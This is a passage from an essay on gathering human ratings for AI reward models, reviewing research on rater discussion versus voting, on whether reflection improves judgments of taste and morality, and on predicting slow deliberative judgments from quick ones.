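5. **Record of what stays unresolved.** A rater can answer "irresolvable", and the group does not have to agree. This keeps a forced agreement from passing for a real one.

If a verdict gets its authority from the procedure behind it, the record also lets outsiders check that the raters followed the rules.

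### What discussion has to beat

Suppose five raters judge a question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5 = 0.346+0.259+0.078 = 0.683$$

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If discussion always brings all five to the same answer, voting afterwards adds nothing, so discussion has to raise individual accuracy above 68.3 per cent to beat a vote without it. A rise from 60 to 66 per cent would look like a success in a research paper, but the developer would have got more accurate judgments by having the raters vote without discussion.

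Raters who learn from each other and still make separate mistakes do much better:

| Individual accuracy after discussion | Majority, if raters always agree | Majority, if mistakes stay independent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 65% | 65% | 76.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 89.6% |

Real groups fall somewhere between the last two columns.

Raters' mistakes are often correlated even before they talk. Suppose each rater gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right but only 30 per cent of those that contain a trap, and there are equal numbers of each. Individual accuracy is still 60 per cent on average. But a majority of five is right on 99.1 per cent of the easy questions and 16.3 per cent of the others, or 57.7 per cent overall. Voting is then slightly worse than asking one person, and adding voters lowers accuracy further. Discussion can therefore beat voting with lower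 accuracy than it would need if mistakes were independent, and a single rater who sees the trap can warn the rest.

### Reading a counterargument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) built a system for questions on which majority voting fails. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are tricky. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but having a job in a place does not by itself count as living there. Without talking to each other, workers gave an answer, justified it, then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds.

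In an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers who only answered the questions were right 59 per cent of the time. Another 116 workers answered, justified their answers, and then reconsidered them after reading someone else's argument. Their final answers were 71 per cent correct, but their first answers were already 66 per cent correct, so more than half of the gain came before they read any arguments. Having to justify an answer may have made them more careful. The researchers could not rule out that the workers who completed the longer task were also a different sort of worker.

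For the same money, the complete system got 84 per cent of 20 difficult sentences right, compared with 58 per cent for a majority vote and 64 per cent for a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight. The votes settled after three or four workers, often on the wrong answer, and hiring more did not help.

Counterarguments can also mislead. In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments moved towards them. Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers who wrote more complex justifications, as measured by a readability formula. In the three-step experiment, these workers' accuracy rose from 63 to 78 per cent. The researchers also wrote some arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46 per cent of the time after reading these and 20 per cent after reading other workers' arguments, but the share of changes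 that ended in the right answer did not differ significantly.

The gains are also hard to interpret because the researchers used only difficult sentences that satisfied the rules, so the right answer was always "yes". Anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their scores, whether or not they reasoned better.

### Arguing back

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them chat. This let workers question each other's arguments, which they can't do when they read a stored one. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and learn to tell a good justification from a poor one. The rules had short names so that they could be cited quickly in an argument.

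On 23 sentences, most of them from MicroTalk, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who only read a counterargument. Each chat took 225 seconds on average, while reading the counterargument and reconsidering took 14.

A second experiment used a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, in which the right word had to relate to one of several clues and avoid others. Accuracy among 12 workers rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. The experiment had only seven puzzles and no comparison group, and workers discussed them with a series of partners, so one person's correct answer could spread. The puzzle also suits discussion unusually well because the best word is hard to find but fairly easy to recognize once somebody explains it.

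Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why workers had changed their answers. In the sentence task, 79 per cent of the changes came from being convinced by an argument about the case, and another 18 per cent came from learning something about the rules. In the puzzle, 28 per cent of changes came from agreeing on what a word or concept meant.

The researchers would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they think a developer may get more value from a larger number of noisy labels. A developer following this advice would train a reward model on quick ratings and test it on discussed ones. The test could reveal a bias that the quick raters share, but only after the reward model had learned it.

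### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 316 workers for their protocol and had them either do the "lived in" type of task or classify product reviews as sarcastic or not. Sarcasm has no official definition, and workers disagreed more on that task from the start.

On the sentences with known answers, discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate. Two smaller groups did not improve detectably. One had 24 workers who only reconsidered their answers, and the other had 26 who also saw that people disagreed with them but not why. Hearing the reasons therefore seems to matter more than knowing that others disagree. However, the researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so if workers gave up on the hardest sentences, measured accuracy would rise even if nobody corrected a mistake.

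Groups agreed less often when members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about one-ninth as high when every member called the case subjective as when none did. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to settle it.

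When groups reached agreement, they were more likely to be right if members had blamed their disagreement on missing context. Workers had to judge by the sentence alone, so a colleague could point out when someone had assumed too much. Groups were less likely to be right if members thought the case needed more expertise than they had, which discussion could not supply.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups in which everyone wrote a similar amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. This surprised them, since people usually think balanced participation is healthy. One possible reason is that someone who understood the rule needed more words to explain it. If so, a protocol that makes everyone contribute equally could do harm.

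The researchers also conclude that their protocol discouraged groupthink, in which people go along with the majority. Groups split two to one adopted the majority's answer about half the time. The other half includes groups that never agreed, so this does not show that groups adopted the lone dissenter's answer as often as the majority's.

### Crowds that talk and crowds that only look

Experiments with numerical estimates show how easily people can mistake agreement for accuracy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Students in groups of 12 answered each question five times and earned money for close estimates. They could not talk to each other, but for some questions they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates between rounds.

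Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates converge sharply and made them more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains what happened:

$$(\text{average estimate}-\text{truth})^2 = \text{average of }(\text{estimate}-\text{truth})^2-\text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 50, 70 and 90. Their average guess is 70, which has a squared error of 900, while their individual squared errors average 1,167. If all three then move to 70, the average individual squared error falls to 900, but the group's error stays the same. A developer who scored each rater separately would record an improvement, although the group would know no more than before. Similarly, if five raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time adopt the majority's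 answer, their individual accuracy rises to 68.3 per cent, but the majority's answer is no more accurate than it was.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found that discussion made a crowd's estimates more accurate. At a public event, 5,180 people each had 20 seconds to answer questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had a minute to agree on an answer to half of the questions. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. The crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent on questions that people reconsidered without discussion, so a second try does not explain the gain.

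One group's answer, however, was no better than the average of five people's separate answers. Discussion made groups less biased on average, but it also pushed different groups further apart, and only an average over several groups cancels that spread. Some invented figures show how both findings can hold. Say that separate answers, averaged five at a time, have a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 400, while group answers have a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 700. Averaging leaves the bias alone and divides the variance by the number of groups:

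| People | Error of separate answers | Error of group answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (1 group) | 400 + 400 = 800 | 100 + 700 = 800 |
| 20 (4 groups) | 400 + 100 = 500 | 100 + 175 = 275 |
| 1,400 (280 groups) | 400 + 1 = 401 | 100 + 3 = 103 |

Navajas and colleagues found that discussion within a single group did not improve accuracy, but that the combined answers of four groups were more accurate than any number of separate answers combined. Accuracy improved further when they took one person's revised answer from each of several groups instead of everyone's from the same few. A developer with 20 raters should therefore prefer four separate panels to one large meeting.

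Whether people discuss their judgments or only see each other's estimates does not by itself determine whether they become more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) contrasts the Zurich result with earlier research in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from others. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on who can influence whom.

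### Discussing what an AI wrote

Raters of AI outputs have usually read the same text before they start talking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested discussion in this setting. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and chose again. Some then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in a small group with a neutral coordinator and chose a third time.

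In the discussion condition, accuracy was 52.0 per cent at first, 63.0 per cent after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. The percentages fit a sample of 127 people, which would mean one fewer correct answer after the discussion than before it. The participants had all read the same debate and had no rulebook or source document to cite, so they may have had little to tell each other. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment likewise gained nothing from questioning AI debaters further.

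Carro and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. After the debate, a simple majority vote reached 62.5 per cent accuracy, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3 per cent. But the voting groups started lower, at 43 and 46 per cent, which explains most of the difference in gains. Voting and discussion ended with nearly the same accuracy, so the main argument for voting is that it costs less.

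Reading an AI debate was more useful. Among participants who read one without any discussion, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer and participants could question it. When each participant discussed the topic with two language models, one assigned to each statement, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. An AI can therefore supply an argument that nobody in a group has thought of, but this experiment gives little reason to include it in the discussion.

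Language models, which developers sometimes use as raters, can also discuss a question. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The decline occurred in panels where two of the three copies had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent without a consensus requirement, while panels of seven copies of the same model did not improve. Instructing a model to believe something false does not closely reproduce an honest mistake, so these figures may not carry over to models that judge in the normal way.

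### Why some groups gain and others don't

Discussion improved judgments most when people could cite a specific rule or piece of evidence. Workers using Cicero could cite a rule by its short name, and a partner could check whether it applied. Raters of chatbot replies could similarly cite the user's request, a source document or a written guideline. When raters have none of these to cite, the most confident or fluent person has an advantage.

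The effect of discussion also depends on who is in the group. Discussion tends to leave a group with more extreme views than its members held on average beforehand, which psychologists call group polarization. This can happen even when every rater is careful. If five raters all lean towards blunt replies for different reasons, each may hear four new reasons for bluntness and none against it. Putting a dissenter in every group, as Schaekermann and colleagues did, makes this less likely. When no dissenter is available, an AI debate could provide the opposing case.

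Dissenters also have to be free to keep dissenting. In the panels of three Claude copies, a judge in the minority gave up its answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel was allowed to disagree, and 54 per cent when it had to reach a consensus. Groups in the Eiffel Tower experiment also had to agree and still did well, but they were estimating a number and could settle on a figure between their estimates. Raters choosing between two replies have no such compromise, so a private second rating is safer.

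### When there is no answer key

The experiments that used questions with known answers show that people can give each other good reasons and recognize them, at least when they have clear rules and some training. The same should be true of the factual part of any judgment. Suppose a rater prefers the critique that lists eight faults in the sixteen-year-old's poem until a colleague points out that the girl called it her first poem. If the rater had overlooked that and now prefers the encouraging reply, she has corrected an error by her own standard.

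The colleague might instead persuade her that encouragement matters more than candour. Accuracy figures can't show whether this change is an improvement, because questions about "lived in" and the height of the Eiffel Tower don't test anyone's aims. Agreement can't replace an answer key either, since, other things being equal, the groups judging sarcasm settled their disputes about as often as the groups with official rules. A developer could at least sort the changes, as Chen and colleagues did with their transcripts, to separate raters who noticed something from raters who adopted a different aim.

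Repeating the discussion with new panels would show how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 60 per cent of all raters prefer the encouraging reply, and every panel of five ends up unanimously choosing the reply most of its members favoured at first. By the earlier calculation, 68.3 per cent of panels will choose the encouraging reply. Two panels picked at random will then disagree 43 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than two individuals, who will disagree 48 per cent of the time.

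A reward model trained on these unanimous verdicts would also exaggerate the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 between the two replies, and a 68.3–31.7 split to a gap of 0.77. The gap nearly doubles although no one has heard a new argument and the population of raters is as divided as before. Developers can detect this only if they keep the independent first ratings alongside the later ones.

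## Does reflection improve judgments of taste and morality?

No reference book lists the better of two replies to a young poet. If a rater thinks it over and changes her mind, we need some other sign that her second verdict is better than her first. There are four obvious candidates:

- it is more stable, so it lasts and doesn't depend on irrelevant details such as which reply she read first;
- it is more coherent, so it fits her other verdicts and the principles she accepts;
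- it is closer to what experts think;
- she is happier with it later, once she has lived with the result.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that reflection improves judgment. A prejudice can last a lifetime and fit with other prejudices, experts may care about different things, and people tend to talk themselves into liking whatever they chose. But if reflection made judgments do worse on these tests, it would be hard to call it an improvement.

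### Jam and university courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) used experts' ratings of strawberry jams as the standard for judging the ratings of 49 college students. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students' and experts' rankings of the five jams was 0.55 for students who wrote about their university subject and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

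Some invented rankings show how large that difference is. If a student puts the experts' favourite jam third but agrees with them on the order of the other four, the correlation is 0.7. It falls to 0.4 if she puts the favourite fourth, and to 0 if she puts it last.

The MIT Press Reader suggests some ordinary explanations. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have written about whatever they could still remember. They may also have felt obliged to give ratings that matched their reasons. In an early version of the experiment, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to be conclusive.

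In a second experiment, 243 students chose which courses to take, and the standard for a good choice was other students' evaluations of those courses. Some participants analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched the evaluations less well than the choices of students who did neither. Rating every attribute also made the courses seem more alike. A developer who has raters score each reply on a long list of criteria could similarly weaken their real preferences between replies.

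The jam experiment supports much less than the claim it is often cited for, that people decide better without thinking. Other research casts doubt on a related theory, that people choose better after a distraction because their unconscious minds keep working on the problem. In one early study, 60 per cent of distracted participants chose the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought carefully. But in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option however they had spent the time. Researchers had also often decided how much each feature of a car mattered. When they asked participants instead, most had chosen the car that best fitted their own priorities, whether or not they had been thinking about the choice.

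### A poster to live with

Wilson and Schooler's first experiment is open to the objection that preferring a different jam from the experts does no harm. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore used the choosers' own later satisfaction as the standard.

In the study, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and, as a surprise gift, chose one in private to take home. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher telephoned to ask whether she had hung the poster, planned to keep it and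 still liked it.

| | No reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Rating, on the day, of the poster they took | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Satisfaction weeks later (0 is average) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

On the day they chose, the women who had given reasons liked their posters at least as much as the other women did. A developer who measured satisfaction right after the choice would have concluded that giving reasons did no harm.

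Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't say why they like a picture, so they write down whatever is easy to put into words. The women found about twice as many good points as bad in each humorous poster, but only slightly more good than bad in each painting. Their ratings then closely followed what they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. This explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. Wilson and colleagues suggest that over the following weeks the women forgot their reasons and went back to judging posters as they usually did.

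That last step is a guess, because nobody asked the women to rate all five posters again. It also doesn't fit all of the data. Women who gave reasons but still chose a painting were less satisfied than women who chose one without giving reasons, though the guess implies they should have been equally satisfied. If the six women who gave reasons and took home a humorous poster had been as satisfied as the rest of their group, about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups would remain. Some women may have switched from one painting to the other, or writing about a picture's faults may have made those faults harder to forget. With groups this small, chance could also explain much of the pattern.

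Giving reasons seemed to do less harm to people who knew about art. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons were much less satisfied than those who didn't (−0.54 against 0.21), while among women who had taken more, the gap was small (−0.02 against 0.14). The difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, but it makes sense if people who know a subject can describe what they actually respond to. Wilson and colleagues would also expect little harm from asking why someone likes a can opener, since the real reasons are easy to state.

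Many people distrust deliberation in matters of taste and love. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments, which found that people see intuitive choices as truer to the person who makes them. Making authenticity matter more in a decision changed participants' views about how far someone should rely on intuition in making it. These are beliefs about good decisions, and they could be wrong. But a rater who thinks she should choose a love poem by feeling might reject the verdict she would reach after analysing it, and a developer who imposed that verdict on her would face the objection that this is paternalistic.

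### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Reflection might improve moral judgments more than judgments of taste, because people expect to have reasons for their moral judgments. Professional philosophers should be especially good at this kind of reflection. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

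Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. All participants rated each action they saw from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Half of the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and could take as long as they liked. They spent about twice as long as the other participants on each boxcar case, with a median of 98 seconds on the first.

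The order of the cases made a large difference. Participants rated Switch at 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. The share of participants who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push came first.

Participants told to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly, and fewer of them gave the two cases in a pair the same rating (39 per cent, compared with 54). But the order of the cases still affected judgments about as much as it did without the instructions, and it affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion did no better. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share giving both cases the same rating rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch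 came second, a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small benefit from either reflection or training. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

The wording of a question had an even stronger effect. Participants chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, compared with 79 per cent when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would die.

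A possible defence of the philosophers is that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would give them a reason to prefer the safe programme under the first wording. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the same words should have had the same effect in the second problem each person saw, and choices there moved closer to an even split.

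Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these two results would lead a reward model to score the gamble 1.3 points above the other programme with one wording and 0.75 points below it with the other. A careful developer would use each wording half the time, which would shrink the gap to 0.2 points in the gamble's favour. That near-tie is a sensible score, but it is not evidence that philosophers are indifferent between the programmes.

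The boxcar results also show how trying to be consistent can make judgments less stable. Someone who has just condemned Push seems to feel some pressure to treat Switch the same way, so she judges it more harshly. Her two verdicts fit together, but she would have reached a different pair if she had seen Switch first. Here, trying to be consistent appears to help lead people to reflective equilibrium by different routes, as sceptics about idealized judgment would expect.

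It is less clear whether such accidents also affect people's principles. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later study, the order made no detectable difference to endorsement of that principle. But philosophers who had seen Push were less likely than those who had seen Drop to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better than harming them impersonally (22 per cent, compared with 32). Most of them had known about such cases for years, so it is odd that seeing one again changed their view of the principle.

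### Strong arguments and two minutes' thought

Besides making moral judgments more stable and coherent, reflection should make people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) seemed to find this effect in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*. Participants read about adult siblings who have consensual sex, then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had two minutes to think before answering.

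The finding has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, both much larger than the original. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. Among 717, the stronger argument persuaded slightly more people, but having time to think did not increase its advantage. The researchers conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people tested.

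Paxton and colleagues had also reported that people accepted more sacrifices for the greater good after working through puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's replication atlas entry for the original paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two more failed replications, at least one of which concerns the puzzles. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes newer research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. This fits the harsher verdicts on Push and Drop but leaves little support for the idea that reflection reliably favours the greater good.

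The arguments people consider seem to matter more than how long they take. Four online experiments published in 2023, with 3,635 participants in total, used Switch and a version of Push. Some participants read a list of arguments against the answer most people give and ticked the ones they were considering. This made them less willing to approve of diverting the trolley in Switch in all four experiments. It changed verdicts on Push in only one, perhaps because people feel more strongly about pushing someone to his death. Arguments for the usual answer had no effect on either case, and neither did waiting two minutes without any arguments.

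In the last experiment, waiting two minutes *after* reading the opposing arguments did lower average approval of Switch, from 4.3 out of 7 when people answered immediately to 3.7 when they had to wait. So time can matter once people have something new to think about. However, the experiments did not compare good arguments with bad ones, so the wait might have given a weak argument just as much influence.

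A one-sided list may also have told participants which answer the researchers expected. This is less of a concern because, in the first two experiments, people who read four arguments on each side changed their views of Switch about as much as people who read eight opposing ones. They had probably already thought of the familiar arguments. Still, being less common doesn't make the new verdicts better, since the majority's verdict might have been right.

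### Asking raters why

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying them to reward models takes some guesswork. Most directly, they suggest that asking raters for written reasons could make their ratings worse. Having to justify an answer may have helped the workers who applied official rules about where someone had lived, but the tone of a condolence letter is harder to put into words than a rule. A rater might prefer the letter that sounds as if a friend had written it, struggle to explain why, and write instead that the other letter is clearer and better organized. If she then changes her rating to match, the reward model will learn to favour neat organization.

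A developer can reduce this risk by recording a rating before asking for reasons, and keeping that rating even if the later one differs. She can also ask only some raters for reasons, then compare how satisfied users are a few weeks after receiving the replies each group preferred. For matters of feeling, she could ask a simpler question, such as which letter the rater would rather receive. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way.

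Even when developers instruct raters to think carefully, they should also vary the order in which raters see replies and arguments, and report how much the verdict depends on that order as well as the average verdict. In the boxcar study, verdicts changed when people reflected, and a developer who saw only that change might have mistaken it for an improvement.

### Drift or a passing shift

Defenders of present wants worry about drift, in which reflection changes a person's values and so moves her idealized verdict away from what she wants now. To show drift, an experiment would have to find a lasting change of verdict that does not come from correcting a factual mistake or depend on irrelevant details. Ideally, the person would also stand by the new verdict after learning what caused the change.

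The poster experiment doesn't meet this test. The women's choices changed, but their later dissatisfaction suggests that they still had the same tastes. They seem to have temporarily relied on reasons that were easy to state. The jam experiment can't show drift either, because it compared ratings on a single occasion and didn't check whether they lasted.

The philosophers' verdicts changed with the order and wording of the questions, which few people would call revising their values. These changes are systematic. If every rater sees Push before Switch, their verdicts will all tend to shift in the same direction, and adding more raters won't correct this.

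The people most likely to have revised their values are those who changed their minds about Switch after reading opposing arguments. The facts of the case stayed the same, and even a balanced list of arguments changed people's minds. But an argument can also remind someone of a principle she already holds, and then she is correcting an oversight rather than revising her values. Participants gave their verdicts within minutes and the researchers did not ask again later, so the change may not have lasted until the next day.

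The fear that reflection will greatly change raters' aims therefore still rests mainly on examples such as the man who came to prefer a lake to a city tour. People's values do change over the years, but these experiments don't establish how much of that change comes from thinking, or whether a few minutes of thinking can produce any of it.

### Weeks instead of minutes

Someone who wants reward models to match fully reflective verdicts can reply that nobody in these experiments reflected for long. The women wrote half a page on each poster, the philosophers took a minute or two, and almost none of them had any help. This falls far short of the reflection Irving and Askell had in mind. A short reflection might do harm that a longer one would undo, just as a beginner who starts thinking about her golf swing may get worse before she gets better.

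The reply is fair, and Wilson and colleagues accept that a longer, deeper analysis might not have had the same bad effects. In another experiment they mention, analysing reasons on four separate occasions changed attitudes about as much as doing so once. Repeating a shallow exercise isn't the same as doing a deep one, but the result suggests that more time alone won't remove the problem.

The reply is harder to defend for philosophers. Many had studied these dilemmas for years, with access to the best published arguments, and 40 per cent said they already had a stable opinion about them. Long, informed reflection should have left them with verdicts that didn't depend on which of two short stories they read first. Perhaps they answered from instinct rather than from their considered views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still doubt that the order would change the answers of the most eminent writers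 on the subject, though they have found no level of expertise that protects people from the effect.

A researcher could test the reply directly by randomly assigning people to quick or long reflection. People in the long group would each spend about ten hours over several weeks on a few moral cases and a few pairs of chatbot responses. They would read the strongest arguments on each side, check facts, question people who disagree with them, and explain at the end whether they had noticed something new or come to care about something else. Half of each group would see the cases and arguments in one order and half in the reverse order. Three months later, the researcher would ask everyone for their verdicts again, then show them their earlier ones and ask which they stood by.

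The experiment would mainly test whether long reflection reduces the effect of order. Suppose people in the quick version behave like the participants who judged Push and Switch, so that order changes the share giving equal ratings by 21 percentage points. If long reflection removed the effect entirely, the researcher would need about 160 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. The long version would take about 3,200 hours of participants' time. If reflection only halved the effect, she would need more than 600 people in each group.

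If people who started from opposite ends reached the same verdict and kept it for three months, sceptics would have to admit that the order made little difference for that question, although everyone could still be wrong. If the groups still disagreed, a defender of full reflection could say that ten hours was too short, but would then need some other reason to believe that a hundred hours would lead them to agree.

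## Can slow judgments be estimated from quick ones?

No developer can pay raters to spend ten hours reflecting on every pair of replies, so one who wants slow judgments as the ground truth has to collect a few and infer the rest. She could train a model to predict what each rater would conclude after reflection, or estimate only how often, on average, a reward model agrees with slow judgments. She could also have AI systems argue in front of a rater, in the hope that a few minutes of good argument lead the rater to the same judgment as weeks of thought would.

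### Blue whales and politicians

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict individual slow judgments. A single slow label might take five hours of research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments* by Ought, their partner organization, so the researchers wanted an algorithm that could learn from many quick judgments and only a few slow ones.

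Volunteers recruited through social media completed two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, they used rough estimates to judge claims such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms". They could calculate but not look anything up. In the political task, they judged statements by American politicians and journalists, and could search the web. In both tasks, they gave the probability that each claim was true.

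Participants judged each claim they were shown in three stages. For a Fermi comparison, they had 15 seconds, then another 60 to revise their answer, then another 180. For a political claim, the stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could finish early, and a political judgment took at most eight minutes in total. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments of 2,379 Fermi comparisons and 7,974 judgments of 1,769 political claims.

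They then hid some of the slow judgments and had algorithms predict them. An algorithm's score is the average of (*h* − *ĥ*)² over the hidden judgments, where *h* is a person's slow judgment and *ĥ* is the prediction, and lower is better. If a person's slow judgment was 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.04 and a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.16.

| Prediction | Fermi | Political |
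|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same method, with 97% of slow judgments removed from training | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| A neural network | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best method was a regression on everyone's judgments of the same question, ignoring who had made them. Its error was 29 per cent lower than that of always guessing 50 per cent for Fermi comparisons, and 10 per cent lower for political claims. It did nearly as well when trained on very few slow judgments, which seems to be what a developer needs.

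Evans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their data were a poor testbed, chiefly because quick and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and people seldom changed quick answers they had been confident about. An algorithm can do well on such data without learning what deliberation changes.

The data had other weaknesses. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled, so an algorithm had little chance to learn how one person's judgments differ from another's. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn what makes a question hard. To keep training and test data apart, the researchers hid most people's own quick answers to the test questions from the algorithm. The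 errors in the table therefore mostly measure how well other people's answers predict a person's slow judgment, rather than how well that person's own quick answer does.

The row for the correct answer shows that slow judgments are not interchangeable with the truth. Predicting that everyone would reach the right answer with full confidence did much worse than always guessing 50 per cent, because people are often still unsure or wrong after a few minutes. Knowing the facts did help once the predictions allowed for this. On political claims, these adjusted predictions beat every real method, so an algorithm that could work out the facts for itself should also do better.

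Evans and colleagues recommended harder tasks, in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. They also thought questions of taste would suit the method, since it doesn't require a correct answer. They had started on one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Of their three tasks, this was the most similar to rating a chatbot's reply.

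### A language model as the quick rater

The language models of 2018 helped little with such a small dataset. Current models contain far more knowledge, and some recent work on the same cost problem uses a language model in place of the quick human rater. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) start with cheap scores from a language model, buy expensive "oracle" labels for a small share of the replies, and use these to learn how to predict oracle labels from the scores. An oracle label could be an expert's judgment or a measure of user satisfaction.

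They tested this by comparing five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with oracle labels that cost 16 times as much as the cheap scores. When they bought oracle labels for 5 per cent of the replies, they ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 per cent of the time at about a fourteenth of the full cost. Accuracy averaged 94 per cent over all the settings they tried. Without the conversion, confidence intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the right value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

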